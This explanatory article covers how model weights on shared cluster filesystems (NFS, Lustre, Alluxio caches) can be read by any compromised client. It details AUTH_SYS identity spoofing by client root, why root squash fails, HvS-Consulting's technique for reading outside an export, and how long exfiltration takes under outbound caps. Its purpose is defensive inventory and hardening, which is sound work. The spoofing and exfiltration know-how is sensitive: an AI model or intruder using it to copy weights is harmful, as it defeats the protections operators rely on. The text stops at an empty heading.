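# Shared cluster filesystems as a read path to model weights

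## Why serving fleets keep model weights on a shared filesystem

A network filesystem lets many machines read the same files as if they were stored locally. Companies that run large language models often use one to hold weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Each serving node (a machine with accelerators, usually GPUs, that loads weights and answers users' requests) then reads from a single copy, which saves time and money. But this also gives every node access to files it may not need, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

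### What the files are

Most open language models come in the safetensors format. Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for model files, describes the format in its *Safetensors documentation* as a fast and safe way to store tensors, the arrays of numbers that a model computes with. Under Hugging Face's specification, the first 8 bytes of a file give the length of a JSON header, which lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers follow the header. The layout does not encrypt them or tie them to a machine.

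Large models are split into numbered files called shards. The file listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a coding model with a trillion parameters, includes 64 shards, most of them 9.81 GB, along with a 23.6 MB index and some small tokenizer files. The files total 554 GiB, or about 595 GB.

When a serving node starts, its inference engine (the program that runs the model; vLLM is a common open-source one) opens the shards and copies their tensors into GPU memory, usually by way of the machine's ordinary memory. If a model is split across several GPUs, each receives only its own part. The node can't answer requests until loading finishes, and according to Microsoft (2026), a new instance of the engine must load tens of gigabytes first. Engineers call this delay a cold start.

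### Mounts, users and root

Mounting a filesystem attaches it to a directory. After a node mounts a remote filesystem at `/models`, any program on the node can open `/models/code-large` with the same calls it would use for a local file. The machine that mounts the filesystem is the client, the machine that answers its requests is the server, and the part of the filesystem that several machines mount is the share.

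Many fleets also use Kubernetes, a system for placing programs on a pool of machines. Kubernetes runs each program in a container, an isolated package of the program and its files, and starts containers in small groups called pods. A pod requests storage through a persistent volume claim (PVC). If the claim has the access mode ReadWriteMany, pods on many machines can mount the same storage at once.

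Unix systems decide who may read a file by the file's owner, its group and a row of permission bits, known as POSIX permissions after the standard that defines them. A made-up share with three models might list like this, with sizes and dates left out:

```
drwxr-x---  svc-chat   chat   chat-large
drwxr-x---  svc-code   code   code-large
drwxr-xr-x  svc-embed  embed  embed-small
```

The `d` marks a directory. Three sets of three letters follow, for the owner, the group and everyone else. In each set, `r` means read, `w` means write, and `x` means execute, which on a directory means permission to enter it. The user `svc-code` may do anything in `code-large`, members of the group `code` may list and enter it, and others have no access. A program running as `svc-chat` can see that `code-large` exists but cannot open a shard inside it. Anyone can enter `embed-small`.

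The filesystem records users as numbers, and each machine displays the name its own table gives for a number. User number 0 is root. A machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) lets root read any file on a local disk regardless of its permission bits, and root can also start a program under any other user's number. On a network filesystem the files are on another machine, so what root can do with them depends on what the server accepts.

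### Three arrangements, and one read through each

The oldest and simplest arrangement is NFS, the Network File System. A server exports a directory to a list of clients, which mount it. In *LLM Model Storage with NFS* (2025), a guide from the cloud provider DigitalOcean, the operator runs one job to download a model from Hugging Face onto the NFS share. Every vLLM pod then mounts the share and loads the model from it.

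When vLLM opens the first shard, the node's kernel, acting as the NFS client, sends the server a request to look up the path and receives a file handle that identifies the file. The kernel then sends read requests, each containing the handle, a starting position and a length. The server checks whether each request is allowed, reads the bytes from its disks and sends them back. In this basic form, one server does all of this work, which limits read speed. Zhang warns in *Azure Managed Lustre for GPU VMSS Clusters* that NFS on a single virtual machine becomes a bottleneck as a GPU cluster grows.

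Lustre, a parallel filesystem long used in national research laboratories, splits the work among several kinds of server. The Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Architecture for Admins* gives the division:

- The management server (MGS) holds the configuration by which clients and servers find one another.
- Metadata servers (MDS) hold names, directories, permissions and each file's layout, meaning the record of where its pieces are.
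- Object storage servers (OSS) hold the contents, on storage volumes called object storage targets (OSTs).

When a client wants a shard stored on Lustre, it asks the metadata server to open the file. That server checks the file's permissions and returns its layout. The client then reads pieces of the shard directly from several object storage servers at once. Lustre is fast because these reads run in parallel and bypass the metadata server. This design also matters to anyone who studies access, because the server that checks permissions is separate from the servers that send the data. A single Lustre filesystem may have hundreds or even thousands of clients.

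The third arrangement keeps the master copy in object storage, a cloud service that stores files as named objects in "buckets" and serves them over the web to clients with the right credentials. A cache sits between the buckets and the nodes. Alluxio, a commercial product that provides such a cache, spreads the cached data over worker processes, which usually run on the same machines as the engines and store data on local solid-state disks. FUSE, the Linux interface that lets an ordinary process present remote data as a mounted filesystem, makes the data appear on each node as an ordinary directory.

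A read through Alluxio takes more hops. Suppose the operator has connected the bucket folder `my-bucket/data` to Alluxio's path `/data`, which appears under the node's FUSE mount as `/mnt/alluxio/fuse/data`. When vLLM opens a shard there, the kernel forwards the request to the Alluxio FUSE process, which uses the file's path to compute which worker is responsible for it and contacts that worker directly. If the worker has the relevant pages (4 MiB pieces of the file, by default), it returns them. Otherwise, it fetches them from the bucket, stores them and returns them. vLLM never presents a credential for the bucket, because Alluxio accesses the storage on its behalf. The kernel doesn't check the permission bits by default either, because FUSE leaves access policy to the filesystem behind it, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

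Fleets can also do without a shared mount. They can download weights to each node's local disk, copy them from one node to the next, or stream them from object storage into GPU memory. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) proposes another option, packaging weights like container images.

### The case for one copy

If every pod downloads its own model, every crash, software update and burst of traffic triggers another download, and pods that start together compete for bandwidth. Recovery also depends on an outside site. DigitalOcean gives the example of a GPU node that fails while Hugging Face is down or limiting the operator's requests. Its guide shows that when a 15 GB model is already on the share, a second replica is running about 45 seconds after it is requested. NVIDIA's *Model Storage Overview* adds that sharing gives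 all workers the same files.

GPUs that sit idle while a model loads still cost money. Brett Snyder, an engineer at DigitalOcean, calculates that cost for a 720 GB model on a machine with eight H200 GPUs at $27.52 an hour. The transfer takes nine to ten minutes over a 10 Gbps link and wastes more than four dollars of GPU time, while a 40 Gbps NFS share takes two to three minutes and wastes about one dollar. DigitalOcean sells the share, and the calculation leaves out the rent on the 32 TiB of storage that a customer must take to get 40 Gbps. On the company's standard tier, at a flat 1 Gbps, the same model would need 96 minutes. A shared filesystem removes the repeated downloads, but the operator must still buy and tune a fast share to load models quickly.

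Suppliers still recommend the pattern. *Model Caching*, part of NVIDIA's manual for Dynamo, its software for serving models across many machines, lists a shared PVC with a single download job as the first option and says that all Dynamo recipes use it. For large clusters, NVIDIA prefers ModelExpress, which lets a new worker pull weights from the GPU memory of one that is already running. Even then, the shared volume often stays in use, because a worker that finds no running source falls back to storage. NVIDIA advises mounting a PVC on both the ModelExpress server and the workers wherever the storage allows it. Platonov (2026), in *Enhancing Lustre for Modern AI with Disaggregated Storage and ML-Tuned Caching Policies*, presented at a Lustre users' meeting, rated model loading a strong fit for Lustre, though he too works for a storage vendor.

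All of this is advice from vendors, not a survey of what fleets run. Qi and colleagues, who maintain tools for the packaging approach, grant that distributed filesystems take little work to integrate, but object to their weak version control and operational complexity. They also list "unsecured shared filesystems" among the makeshift ways people distribute weights today.

### How fast a shared mount can go

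The best-documented example of tuning comes from NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*. The model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, was 554 GiB and was spread over two nodes with eight H100 GPUs each. Its weights were stored in a 16 TiB filesystem on Azure Managed Lustre, Microsoft's managed Lustre service. The filesystem had four object storage targets (OSTs), each able to deliver about 2 GB/s, for an aggregate of 8 GB/s. The first load took 4,575 seconds (76 minutes), running at roughly one sixtieth of the filesystem's maximum speed.

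NVIDIA found two causes. The first was that vLLM's default loader maps each shard into memory and copies tensors out largely in a single stream of small requests, so it spends most of its time waiting for replies. On one OST, throughput rose with request size, from about 228 MB/s for 128 KiB reads to 854 MB/s for 1 MiB reads and 1.6 GB/s for 16 MiB reads. The remedy was to switch to Run:ai Model Streamer, a loader that uses a pool of threads to issue many large reads at once.

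The second cause was file layout. By default, Lustre often puts a whole file on one OST, which limits the file's read throughput to what that OST can deliver. Striping raises this limit by spreading the file's chunks over several OSTs. With large reads, one shard was read at about 2.0 GB/s from a single OST and about 6.4 GB/s from all four.

With both changes, the load took 318 seconds, about 14 times faster. NVIDIA credits the loader with the larger share of the gain but gives no end-to-end time for either change alone. The result also comes from a single deployment on one filesystem. If the nodes read each byte once, they loaded 554 GiB at about 1.9 GB/s, less than a quarter of the 8 GB/s aggregate. A single pass at the full rate would take around 75 seconds.

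Any program that can read the weight files can benefit from these speedups, not just an inference engine. Striping is a property of the stored file, and NVIDIA notes that it helps every engine, since they all read the same files from the same mount. It helps a backup job or an intruder's copying program just as much. The loader's part of the gain comes from issuing large reads in parallel, which any program can do. At the 6.4 GB/s that NVIDIA measured for one striped shard, a program could read the entire model in about a minute and a half, provided that its machine's network link kept up. Reading the weights is therefore no obstacle, though getting them out of the building is a separate problem. NVIDIA's engineers striped the existing files by having Lustre rewrite all 555 GiB in place, which took about ten minutes and used commands that any pod with the Lustre tools and the mount can issue.

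Read speed also tends to grow with storage capacity. On Azure's service, the number of OSTs rises with the capacity the customer buys, so 128 TiB provides about 64 GB/s, compared with 8 GB/s for 16 TiB. An operator who buys room for more models therefore also gets faster reads of every model on the share.

### One model needed, all of them mounted

In DigitalOcean's set-up, the operator tells vLLM to load one directory, `/models/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3`, but the pod mounts the whole share, `/models`. DigitalOcean presents this as an advantage because any model on the share is "accessible to every pod in your cluster, today and in the future". NVIDIA's pattern is similar: a worker mounts a cache on the shared PVC, where each model has its own directory. With Alluxio, access can be broader still, since a FUSE mount by default exposes the entire Alluxio namespace, including every bucket the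 operator has connected to it.

A serving node needs one model, but the mount usually exposes every model on the share. This matters a great deal when the share holds an unreleased model, a customer's private version and last year's flagship, and some of the nodes that mount it run less trusted software than others. It hardly matters for a company with one public model on the share. The risk depends on which of the other models a node can read and what restricts its access.

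## What a file server checks, and why root on a client defeats it

An NFS server relies only on network messages from a client machine to determine which files that machine may read. Under the default settings, the client itself supplies the reader's identity in those messages, so whoever controls the client can supply a different one.

### One read, check by check

For example, vLLM might run on a serving node under the account `svc-chat`, with user ID (UID) 2002, and open a shard on an NFS share. Red Hat's *Securing NFS* describes two traditional controls on such a read. The server restricts which machines may mount a filesystem, and it enforces file permissions.

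The administrator of a Linux NFS server lists the permitted machines in the exports file, documented in *exports(5)*. An entry can name one machine, a range of network addresses, a pattern of host names, a named group of machines or, with a lone asterisk, every machine that can reach the server. The server checks the source address of each request against this list. By default, it also requires the request to come from a network port numbered below 1024. Unix reserves those ports for root and other privileged programs, so the rule keeps an ordinary user on the client from bypassing the kernel and sending their own requests to the server.

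Next, the server needs to know which user is asking. NFS requests travel inside RPC, a general protocol for calling a procedure on another machine, and every RPC message carries a credential. The default kind is AUTH_SYS, in which the client states the user and group numbers and the server believes them. According to the RPC standard, as reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Appendix A*, the credential has five fields:

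- a stamp, which is an arbitrary number that the client may generate
- the client machine's name
- the UID
- the main group number (GID)
- up to 16 further group numbers

None of these is a password, a key or a signature. *Authentication Mechanisms for ONC RPC* (Chiu, 1999) contrasts AUTH_SYS with a scheme that adds an encrypted timestamp, which the server decrypts to confirm that the client knows the right key. AUTH_SYS has no such check. *Unprivileged NFS access*, an old security note that uses the earlier name AUTH_UNIX, says the server "simply believes anything that the client sends it".

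Last, the server compares the UID and group IDs stated in the request with the file's owner, group and permission bits. Suppose the shard belongs to UID 2002 and group 3000 and has the permission bits `rw-r-----`. The node's kernel has put UID 2002 in the request, and the owner may read, so the server sends the data. A request from UID 2005 that lists group 3000 would also succeed, because the group may read. A request that matched neither the owner nor the group would fail.

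Version 4 of NFS can show a file's owner as a name, such as `svc-chat@example.org`, but under AUTH_SYS it doesn't check identities more carefully than earlier versions. SUSE, in *NFS4 mount shows all ownership as "nobody" or 4294967294*, notes that the RPC layer underneath still works with UIDs and GIDs. Operators can require Kerberos or TLS, which add cryptographic proof of the user or the machine, but an export that specifies neither accepts AUTH_SYS over an unprotected connection.

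### Why root can read as any user

On a well-run client, the kernel copies the numbers in the credential from the process that opened the file. A program running as `svc-chat` cannot make the kernel write 2003 instead of 2002. AUTH_SYS therefore protects reasonably well against ordinary users of a machine whose kernel and root account are trustworthy.

But root can run a program under any UID and group, and the kernel then accurately reports the numbers that root chose. This requires neither a software flaw nor a matching account on the client. Root doesn't have to guess the numbers, because a directory listing on the mount shows each model's owner and group.

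The other checks don't stop root either. Root can use low-numbered ports, and *Unprivileged NFS access* states that requiring them gives no protection against a malicious superuser. The serving node's address is on the export's list because the node has to load a model, and it stays there after an intruder takes over the node through a stolen administrator's login, a kernel bug or an escape from a container.

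The people who build NFS already know about this problem. Red Hat tells administrators in *File Permissions* that once a client has mounted a share with write access, permissions are the only protection each file has, and that root on the client can switch user to reach any file. In a 2007 exchange on the Linux kernel mailing list, Jan Engelhardt described this as the "root hole", in which a person with root, perhaps on their own laptop, mounts the export and becomes another user locally. He hoped that Kerberos would close it. Fields (2007) replied in *Re: NFS4 authentification / fsuid* that Kerberos does tie each request to an authenticated user, but that anyone who gives credentials to a client must still trust its kernel and anyone with root on it.

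On some servers an intruder may not need root. Denis (2023), in *NFS4 secure port*, reported that OneFS, the operating system of a line of storage appliances, enforced the low-port rule for version 3 of NFS but not for version 4, so anyone with an ordinary login on a client could send requests under any identity. This is one administrator's report, but another user replied that people had raised the same question about an earlier release. According to Denis, the answer so far had been to use Kerberos.

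### What root squash changes

Root squash is a server setting that treats requests from a client's root as coming from an unprivileged user. Linux NFS servers apply it by default. When a request carries UID 0, the server replaces it with the UID of an anonymous user, normally 65534, and it does the same for GID 0. It does not change any other UIDs or GIDs, including those "that might be equally sensitive", as the manual page puts it.

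A share with three model directories shows the effect. The listing gives owners and groups as numbers, as the server stores them, and the shards inside have matching permissions:

```
drwxr-xr-x  2001  3000  embed-small
drwxr-x---  2002  3000  chat-large
drwx------  2003  3003  next-large
```

Anyone may read `embed-small`. The owner and members of group 3000, which includes all the serving accounts, may read `chat-large`. Only UID 2003 may read `next-large`, an unreleased model. The table assumes AUTH_SYS and a client that may mount the whole share.

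| Directory | Squash off, root reads as UID 0 | Squash on, root reads as UID 0 | Squash on, root switches user first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `embed-small` (everyone) | All files | All files | All files |
| `chat-large` (common group) | All files | Nothing | All files, as UID 2002 or with group 3000 |
| `next-large` (owner only) | All files | Nothing | All files, as UID 2003 |

With squash on, root can still read everything after one extra step. The tightest permissions in the example give no more protection than the group permissions.

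It's hard to fix this by changing who owns the file. Root squash does protect a file that belongs to UID 0 and GID 0 and is closed to everyone else, because no client can successfully claim to be UID 0. But no serving process can read that file over the export either. To be useful on the share, a model must be readable by some process under some UID or group, and root on any client with the mount can claim the same one. Giving the weights to UID 0 and letting group 3000 read them fails because root squash doesn't stop a client from claiming group 3000.

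Red Hat still advises administrators not to disable root squash unless they must, and that is sound advice. The setting stops a client's root from accidentally changing or deleting other users' files. It also stops software that runs as root and cannot change its user. But it does very little to protect weights from an intruder who has full control of a serving node.

### Coarse permissions on weight directories

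In practice, perhaps few directories on a share are set up like `next-large`. The permission bits allow each file only one group, but a download job may need to write a model's files and dozens of pods may need to read them. The easy solutions are to run everything under one service account, put every serving account in a common group, or open the files to everyone.

Intel's *Model Caching* instructions cover a set of containers that download and run models. Each container runs as UID 1001 and GID 0 by default and must be able to write to the cache directory, or the download may fail. Intel first suggests letting every user write to the directory and setting the sticky bit, which stops users from deleting each other's files but not from reading them. Where a world-writable directory is inappropriate, Intel suggests giving write access to the container's group and making new subdirectories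 inherit that group. On Kubernetes, a setting on the pod makes a new PVC writable by group 0.

Each of these steps solves a real problem and does little harm on a disk that serves one model. They do more harm on a shared cache, because all of the containers have the same default UID. If ten containers fill one cache with ten models, UID 1001 owns all ten, and even owner-only permissions would not keep one container from reading another's model.

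Relying on group 0 also conflicts with root squash. An NFS server with squash on replaces GID 0 as well as UID 0, so a container that needs group 0 for access would lose it. An operator who sees the resulting permission error can open the directory to everyone or turn root squash off, and both make the weights easier to read. Giving the containers an additional, non-zero group would be better, but the operator would have to understand the error to think of it.

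Intel cautions that mounting an existing Hugging Face cache into a container brings in the user's login token along with the models. If the cache is on a share, anyone who can read the token might use it to download restricted models that the share doesn't hold.

Assigning one group to each model would be tidier, but an AUTH_SYS credential holds only a primary group and 16 others. An account that serves 20 models could not list all their groups.

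Where serving accounts share a group or a UID, an intruder doesn't need root to read other models' weights. Taking over the inference engine is enough, because it already runs under a UID or GID that the file server accepts for all the models those accounts serve.

### Reading outside the exported directory

An operator who can't rely on permissions might export each model separately, but on a Linux server with default settings, this may not keep a client from reaching the other models. Suppose the operator exports `/srv/models/embed-small` to the test machines and an unreleased model, `/srv/models/next-large`, to two production nodes. A test machine couldn't mount the unreleased model, but it might still reach the model's files because of how NFS identifies files.

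After a client looks up a file, it refers to the file by a handle instead of its path. On Linux, a handle identifies the filesystem and typically contains the file's inode number, which identifies the file within that filesystem, and a generation number, which distinguishes successive files that reuse the same inode number. Neither number is secret, and a client can construct a handle that the server never gave it. *kNFSD Signed Filehandles* (Coddington, 2026) explains that the server must accept a correct handle however the client obtained it. Restrictions on the path, whether from parent directories or the export, then no longer apply.

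Linux does have a check for this. With the option `subtree_check`, the server confirms that each requested file lies inside the exported directory as well as on the right filesystem. To make that possible, it has to put information about the file's location in the handle, which can cause errors when someone renames a file that a client has open. The developers decided that the check caused more trouble than it was worth, and since version 1.1.0 of the NFS tools it has been off by default. (One paragraph of *exports(5)* recommends `no_subtree_check` as the protection against guessed handles. The page's own entry for that option shows that it turns the check off, so the paragraph must mean the opposite.)

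HvS-Consulting, a German security company, showed what the default allows. Its testers could read and write files outside an export, on the same filesystem, under five conditions:

- The server runs Linux.
- Subtree checking is off.
- The filesystem's top directory has a predictable inode number, as it does on many common filesystems.
- The export is a subdirectory and not the top of the filesystem.
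- The attacker can mount the export.

The predictable number matters because a client with a handle for the top directory can look up everything below it in the ordinary way. It doesn't have to guess a handle for each file. HvS-Consulting found the conditions met "quite often" in practice, and versions 3 and 4 of NFS equally exposed. How far a client can get depends on the server's filesystem:

| Filesystem | What a client can reach outside the export | How far HvS-Consulting took it |
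|---|---|---|
| ext4 | The rest of the filesystem | Tested and built into its tools |
| xfs | The rest of the filesystem | Tested and built into its tools |
| btrfs | Every subvolume and snapshot, even unmounted ones | Tested and built into its tools |
| ZFS | Only the dataset that holds the export | Internal proof of concept |

Subvolumes are separate file trees within one btrfs filesystem. Snapshots are frozen copies of earlier states, so they can expose a model that the operator has since deleted. ZFS offers the best protection because an operator can give each model its own dataset, which ZFS treats as a separate filesystem. HvS-Consulting judged the attack on ZFS too unlikely in practice to build into its tools, because it required trying many handles and the appliances the company examined had secure defaults.

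Permissions on the file itself still apply to a request with a forged handle, but under AUTH_SYS, root on the client can claim the owner's UID. HvS-Consulting gives the example of a freshly installed Debian server that exports a directory on its system disk. Root squash stops a client from acting as UID 0, which owns the server's file of password hashes, but not as group 42, which can also read the file. An operator who keeps weights on the server's system disk may therefore expose the server itself as well as the other models.

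The company says the issues follow from how NFS is meant to work, so there is no bug for a patch to fix. It also says, in the introduction to its findings reprinted in the ITSEC Newsletter (2025), that it did not audit the NFS code. Red Hat's *Securing NFS Mount Options* tells administrators to export only entire filesystems, because a client can sometimes "break out" of an exported subdirectory. Storing models in separate exported directories of one filesystem therefore does not isolate them from each other by default.

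Separate filesystems isolate data much better if the operator exports each one individually. The export option `crossmnt` undoes this isolation because it automatically exports every filesystem mounted beneath the parent. HvS-Consulting also mentions a possible way to reach other filesystems when root squash is off and the attacker can force the NFS server to restart, but it published no details.

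If the models must stay on one filesystem, the operator can turn subtree checking back on. The usual objection to it is weaker here. *exports(5)* recommends the check for filesystems that are mostly read-only, see few renames and have exported subdirectories, and many weight shares fit that description.

A newer defence makes handles hard to forge. Coddington was concerned that a client could guess the handles of files inside a closed directory. In his test on a single machine, finding the right generation number took up to about 20 hours, and he estimated about 24 hours over a network. In his solution, the server appends an 8-byte code, computed with a secret key, to every handle and rejects any handle whose code is wrong. Lever (2026), in *[GIT PULL] NFSD changes for the v7.1 merge window*, announced the feature for Linux 7.1. It is off by default, and the administrator must supply a key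 and enable `sign_fh` for each export. Linux-NFS Archive messages show that it also needs matching changes to the NFS tools, so an older server will not have it.

Signing should block forged handles for files outside an export, but it does not hide a genuine handle, make one expire, or change how the server identifies users. According to the documentation in Coddington's *NFSD: Sign filehandles*, signing is meant to protect path restrictions. Root on a client allowed to mount the whole share can still look up `next-large` as UID 2003 and receive a properly signed handle.

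### How far Lustre works the same way

Lustre has the same central weakness by default, because its metadata server checks a file's permissions against a UID that the client supplies. The server is stricter about groups. *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration* (Gouge, 2015) gives the example of a user named Jane, with UID 3013 and GID 4069, who requests a file that only its owner, UID 3456, and members of group 4443 may read. The metadata server checks a user directory to see whether UID 3013 belongs to group 4443, rather than relying on the client for that information.

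The Lustre Operations Manual's *Programming Interfaces* chapter describes this lookup, which Lustre calls the identity upcall. The server passes the supplied UID to a helper program, which returns the user's additional groups. If the administrator has disabled the upcall, the server relies on the client for the UID, the GID and one additional group. If the upcall fails, the client may supply one additional group.

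The lookup stops a client from inventing a long list of extra groups for a user, but it doesn't prove that the request came from that user. Root on a client can switch to the UID of a real group member, and the directory will confirm the membership. Group membership doesn't matter for `next-large`, which only its owner may read, so root just sends the owner's UID, 2003.

Lustre also has root squash, but operators can't assume that it is on. Without it, root on any client can read, modify or delete any file, according to the Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*. The Lustre Operations Manual's *Mapping UIDs and GIDs with Nodemap* chapter describes squashing as the default for clients under a nodemap, a policy that groups clients and limits their powers. The managed Lustre services from Google Cloud (*IP-based access control*), AWS (*Lustre root squash*) and Oracle (*Updating File System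 Root Squash Configuration*) leave it off until the customer configures it. On a new filesystem from any of them, a client's root has the powers in the table's "squash off" column and doesn't need to switch user.

Google Cloud describes the checks in its version of the setting as best effort, not a security guarantee. They depend on the client's network address, and Google warns that a machine able to forward other machines' traffic could impersonate a different address. It prefers to keep users from becoming root on the clients at all. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, similarly writes that when a nodemap identifies clients by address, the address is trustworthy only if users lack root on the client or the client proves its identity with a cryptographic key.

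## Counting which machines can read which models

Root on a client machine can claim almost any user's identity, so an operator can't tell who can read a model from the permissions on its directory. A table listing each machine the file server admits and the models that root on that machine could read is more useful. By comparing the table with what each machine needs, the operator can see which access could be removed without stopping any work.

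### Making the inventory

The table has a row for each client and a column for each model. An operator can build it in four steps:

1. List the models on each share. Do this on the server, because a client may not show every directory. Record each model's path, owner, group and filesystem, and include old versions, customers' private models, unreleased models and snapshots.
2. List every client the server admits. Take the list from the server's configuration, not from the machines that happen to be connected. An export to a network range with 65,536 addresses admits all of them, including machines that nobody has installed yet. Besides serving nodes, look for the notebook machines on which researchers try out code, and for the machines that run download jobs, backups and administration.
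3. Record what root on each client could read under the server's rules. On an NFS share that uses AUTH_SYS, this is normally every model, with or without root squash. If the server exports a subdirectory with subtree checking off, it may be every model on the same filesystem. The model path in the inference engine's settings doesn't count as a limit, since root can ignore it.
4. Compare this with what each client needs. Deployment settings show which model a node loads today, but the period should be long enough to cover reassignments. A node that switches models every week needs more than one.

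On Kubernetes, the client is usually the node, because the node's kernel mounts the share. Every node that could run a pod with the shared claim therefore belongs in the table, even if no such pod is running there now. Root on the file server and anyone who holds the credential for a bucket behind a cache can read everything without mounting the share, so they need rows too.

Here is a small example inventory, with invented clients, for a share that holds `embed-small`, `chat-large` and `next-large`. The server exports the whole share under AUTH_SYS with root squash on.

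| Client | Models it needs | Models its root could read |
|---|---|---|
| Serving node A | `chat-large` | All three |
| Serving node B | `embed-small` | All three |
| Notebook machine | `embed-small` | All three |
| Download machine | `embed-small` | All three |
| Backup machine | All three | All three |

Only the backup machine needs `next-large`, but root on any of the five machines can read it. The last column is a deduction from the server's configuration and has not been tested from a client.

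### Two counts

Two numbers summarise the table. The first is the number of models each client can read, which is how many models an intruder can read after taking over that machine. In the small example, it is three for every client. The second is the number of clients that can read each model, which is how many machines the operator has to defend to keep that model safe. In the example, it is five for every model.

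Adding up either count over the whole table gives the number of client-model pairs. The five clients have 15 pairs and need seven.

The number of models each machine can read and the number of machines that can read each model help with different decisions. If a poorly protected notebook machine can read 20 models, the operator should look at that machine's mount. If 400 machines can read one valuable model, the operator should look at where the model is stored. An average over the fleet would hide both problems.

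### A fleet of 400 nodes

In a hypothetical fleet, 400 serving nodes mount one share that holds 20 models of 554 GiB each. One model runs on 220 nodes. The other 180 nodes run 18 services, each with its own model on 10 nodes. The last model is unreleased and runs on no nodes.

If the share is open, root on every node can read every model, which makes 400 nodes × 20 models = 8,000 client-model pairs. Each node needs only the model it serves, so the service needs 400 of those pairs and the other 7,600 are unnecessary.

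To turn the counts into a risk, assume that each node has a 0.1% chance per year of falling to an intruder who gains root, and that the nodes fall independently of each other. A node then gets through the year safely with probability 0.999, and *k* nodes all do so with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that an intruder can read a model that *k* nodes can read is therefore:

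```
1 - 0.999^k
```

For 400 nodes this comes to 33%. The table compares the open share with two ways of restricting it. In the pooled arrangement, any of the 180 smaller nodes can read any of the 18 smaller models, which lets the operator move services freely among those nodes. In the strictest arrangement, each node can read only the model it serves.

| | Open share | Small models pooled | Own model only |
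|---|---|---|---|
| Client-model pairs | 8,000 | 3,460 | 400 |
| Yearly risk to the large model | 33% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Yearly risk to each small model | 33% | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| Yearly risk to the unreleased model | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that some node falls | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Restricting the share reduces the number of models an intruder can read from one compromised node, from all 20 on the open share to one when each node can read only its own model. The expected number of models within an intruder's reach over the year falls from 6.6 to about 0.4. The last row never changes because restricting the share doesn't make any node harder to break into.

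The large model gains least because 220 nodes need to read it, and no file server rule can bring its risk below 19.8% unless those nodes become more secure. The unreleased model gains most, and it's probably the easiest to move because no service depends on it. An operator with time for only one change should start with the unreleased model.

The unreleased model's risk is zero only when counting serving nodes alone. If a backup machine and a download machine can also read everything, and each has the same 0.1% chance of compromise, the unreleased model's risk is 0.2% and each small model's is 1.2%. Those two machines would deserve more protection than any serving node, since compromising either one would still expose all 20 models.

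The 0.1% figure is an assumption. At 0.01% per node, every model on the open share would have a 3.9% chance of being stolen, while confinement would reduce that to 2.2% for the large model and 0.1% for each small one. At 1%, the chance would be 98% on the open share and 89% for the large model even with confinement. The models stay in the same order of risk, so the calculation is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting a theft.

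### When one flaw opens many nodes

Real nodes are not independent, because they tend to run the same operating system image and inference engine, and the same administrators can log in to all of them. A single kernel bug, stolen login or poisoned software update could give an intruder root access across the fleet. An intruder on one node may also use it to attack others.

Suppose there is a 5% chance per year, on top of the independent 0.1% per node, that one flaw opens all 400 nodes to the same intruder. Every model on the open share then has a 36.3% chance per year of being exposed. If each node is confined to its own model, the chance is 23.8% for the large model and 5.9% for each small model, with most of the small models' risk coming from the shared flaw. Confinement now cuts a small model's risk to about one sixth, compared with about one thirty-third without the shared flaw. The unreleased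 model's risk stays at zero, provided the flaw doesn't also affect the file server.

Correlation can also make a breach rarer. If the whole 0.1% came from a single shared flaw, the chance that at least one node is compromised would be 0.1% instead of 33%. But a breach would then give the intruder all 19 models in service, however carefully the operator had confined each node.

The general remedy is to mix technologies, so that a method that works against one component is less likely to work against the others. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends this but warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes. Its advice is reprinted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI systems that must withstand the most capable state attackers. The draft applies the advice to network encryptors, requiring two from different suppliers on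 each link between sites. Running several operating systems across a serving fleet would be much more work. Giving each pool of nodes its own administrator logins and updating the pools on different days would provide some of the benefit with less work.

### Reading is faster than getting data out

The 20 models total 11,080 GiB, or about 11.9 TB. At 8 GB/s, the aggregate speed of the Lustre filesystem in NVIDIA's loading test, reading all of them takes about 25 minutes. A single node would need a network link of at least 64 Gbps to read at that speed. With a 10 Gbps link, it would need a little over two and a half hours.

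Those times are for reading inside the cluster. An intruder who wants to run a model elsewhere must also send it out, and the outbound connection may be far slower than the storage network.

| Speed of the way out | One model | All 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 79 minutes | 26 hours |
| 100 Mbps | 13 hours | 11 days |
| 10 Mbps | 5.5 days | 110 days |

Some developers limit outbound speed for this reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), on protecting the weights of its Claude models, reports "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments that hold them. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that an intruder would find it very hard to send out a model before someone notices. It also says the work has already forced it to understand how data leaves its systems, which helps with detection.

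Thiergart and colleagues go further and call for a cap enforced by hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. They state that this assumes the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where outputs are too large, they suggest shrinking them first, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

The assumption is weaker for small files, because a 15 GB model can be sent out in under three and a half hours at 10 Mbps. The location of the cap also matters. A 10 Mbps limit on each of 400 nodes allows 4 Gbps in total, so if one flaw compromises all of them, they could send out a 554 GiB model in about 20 minutes. A limit on the boundary that all the nodes share avoids this problem.

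An outbound cap slows the theft of any model, while a short list of readers for each model limits which ones an intruder can take from a given machine. On an open share, someone who breaks into a node that serves a minor model can use the whole outbound allowance to copy the unreleased one.

### What published guidance asks about copies and readers

Much of the current guidance builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It focuses on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's design or training data. Their size makes copying easier to notice, and most uses don't need flexible read access to the full files. RAND therefore favours interfaces that let people and programs use a model without being able to copy it. A shared mount instead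 gives every client ordinary read access to whole files.

Weights are also easy to count. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the same framework to techniques and know-how, points out that these are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Unlike weights, they generally can't be isolated as a single digital object. An inventory of weights can therefore be much closer to complete.

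#### People and machines

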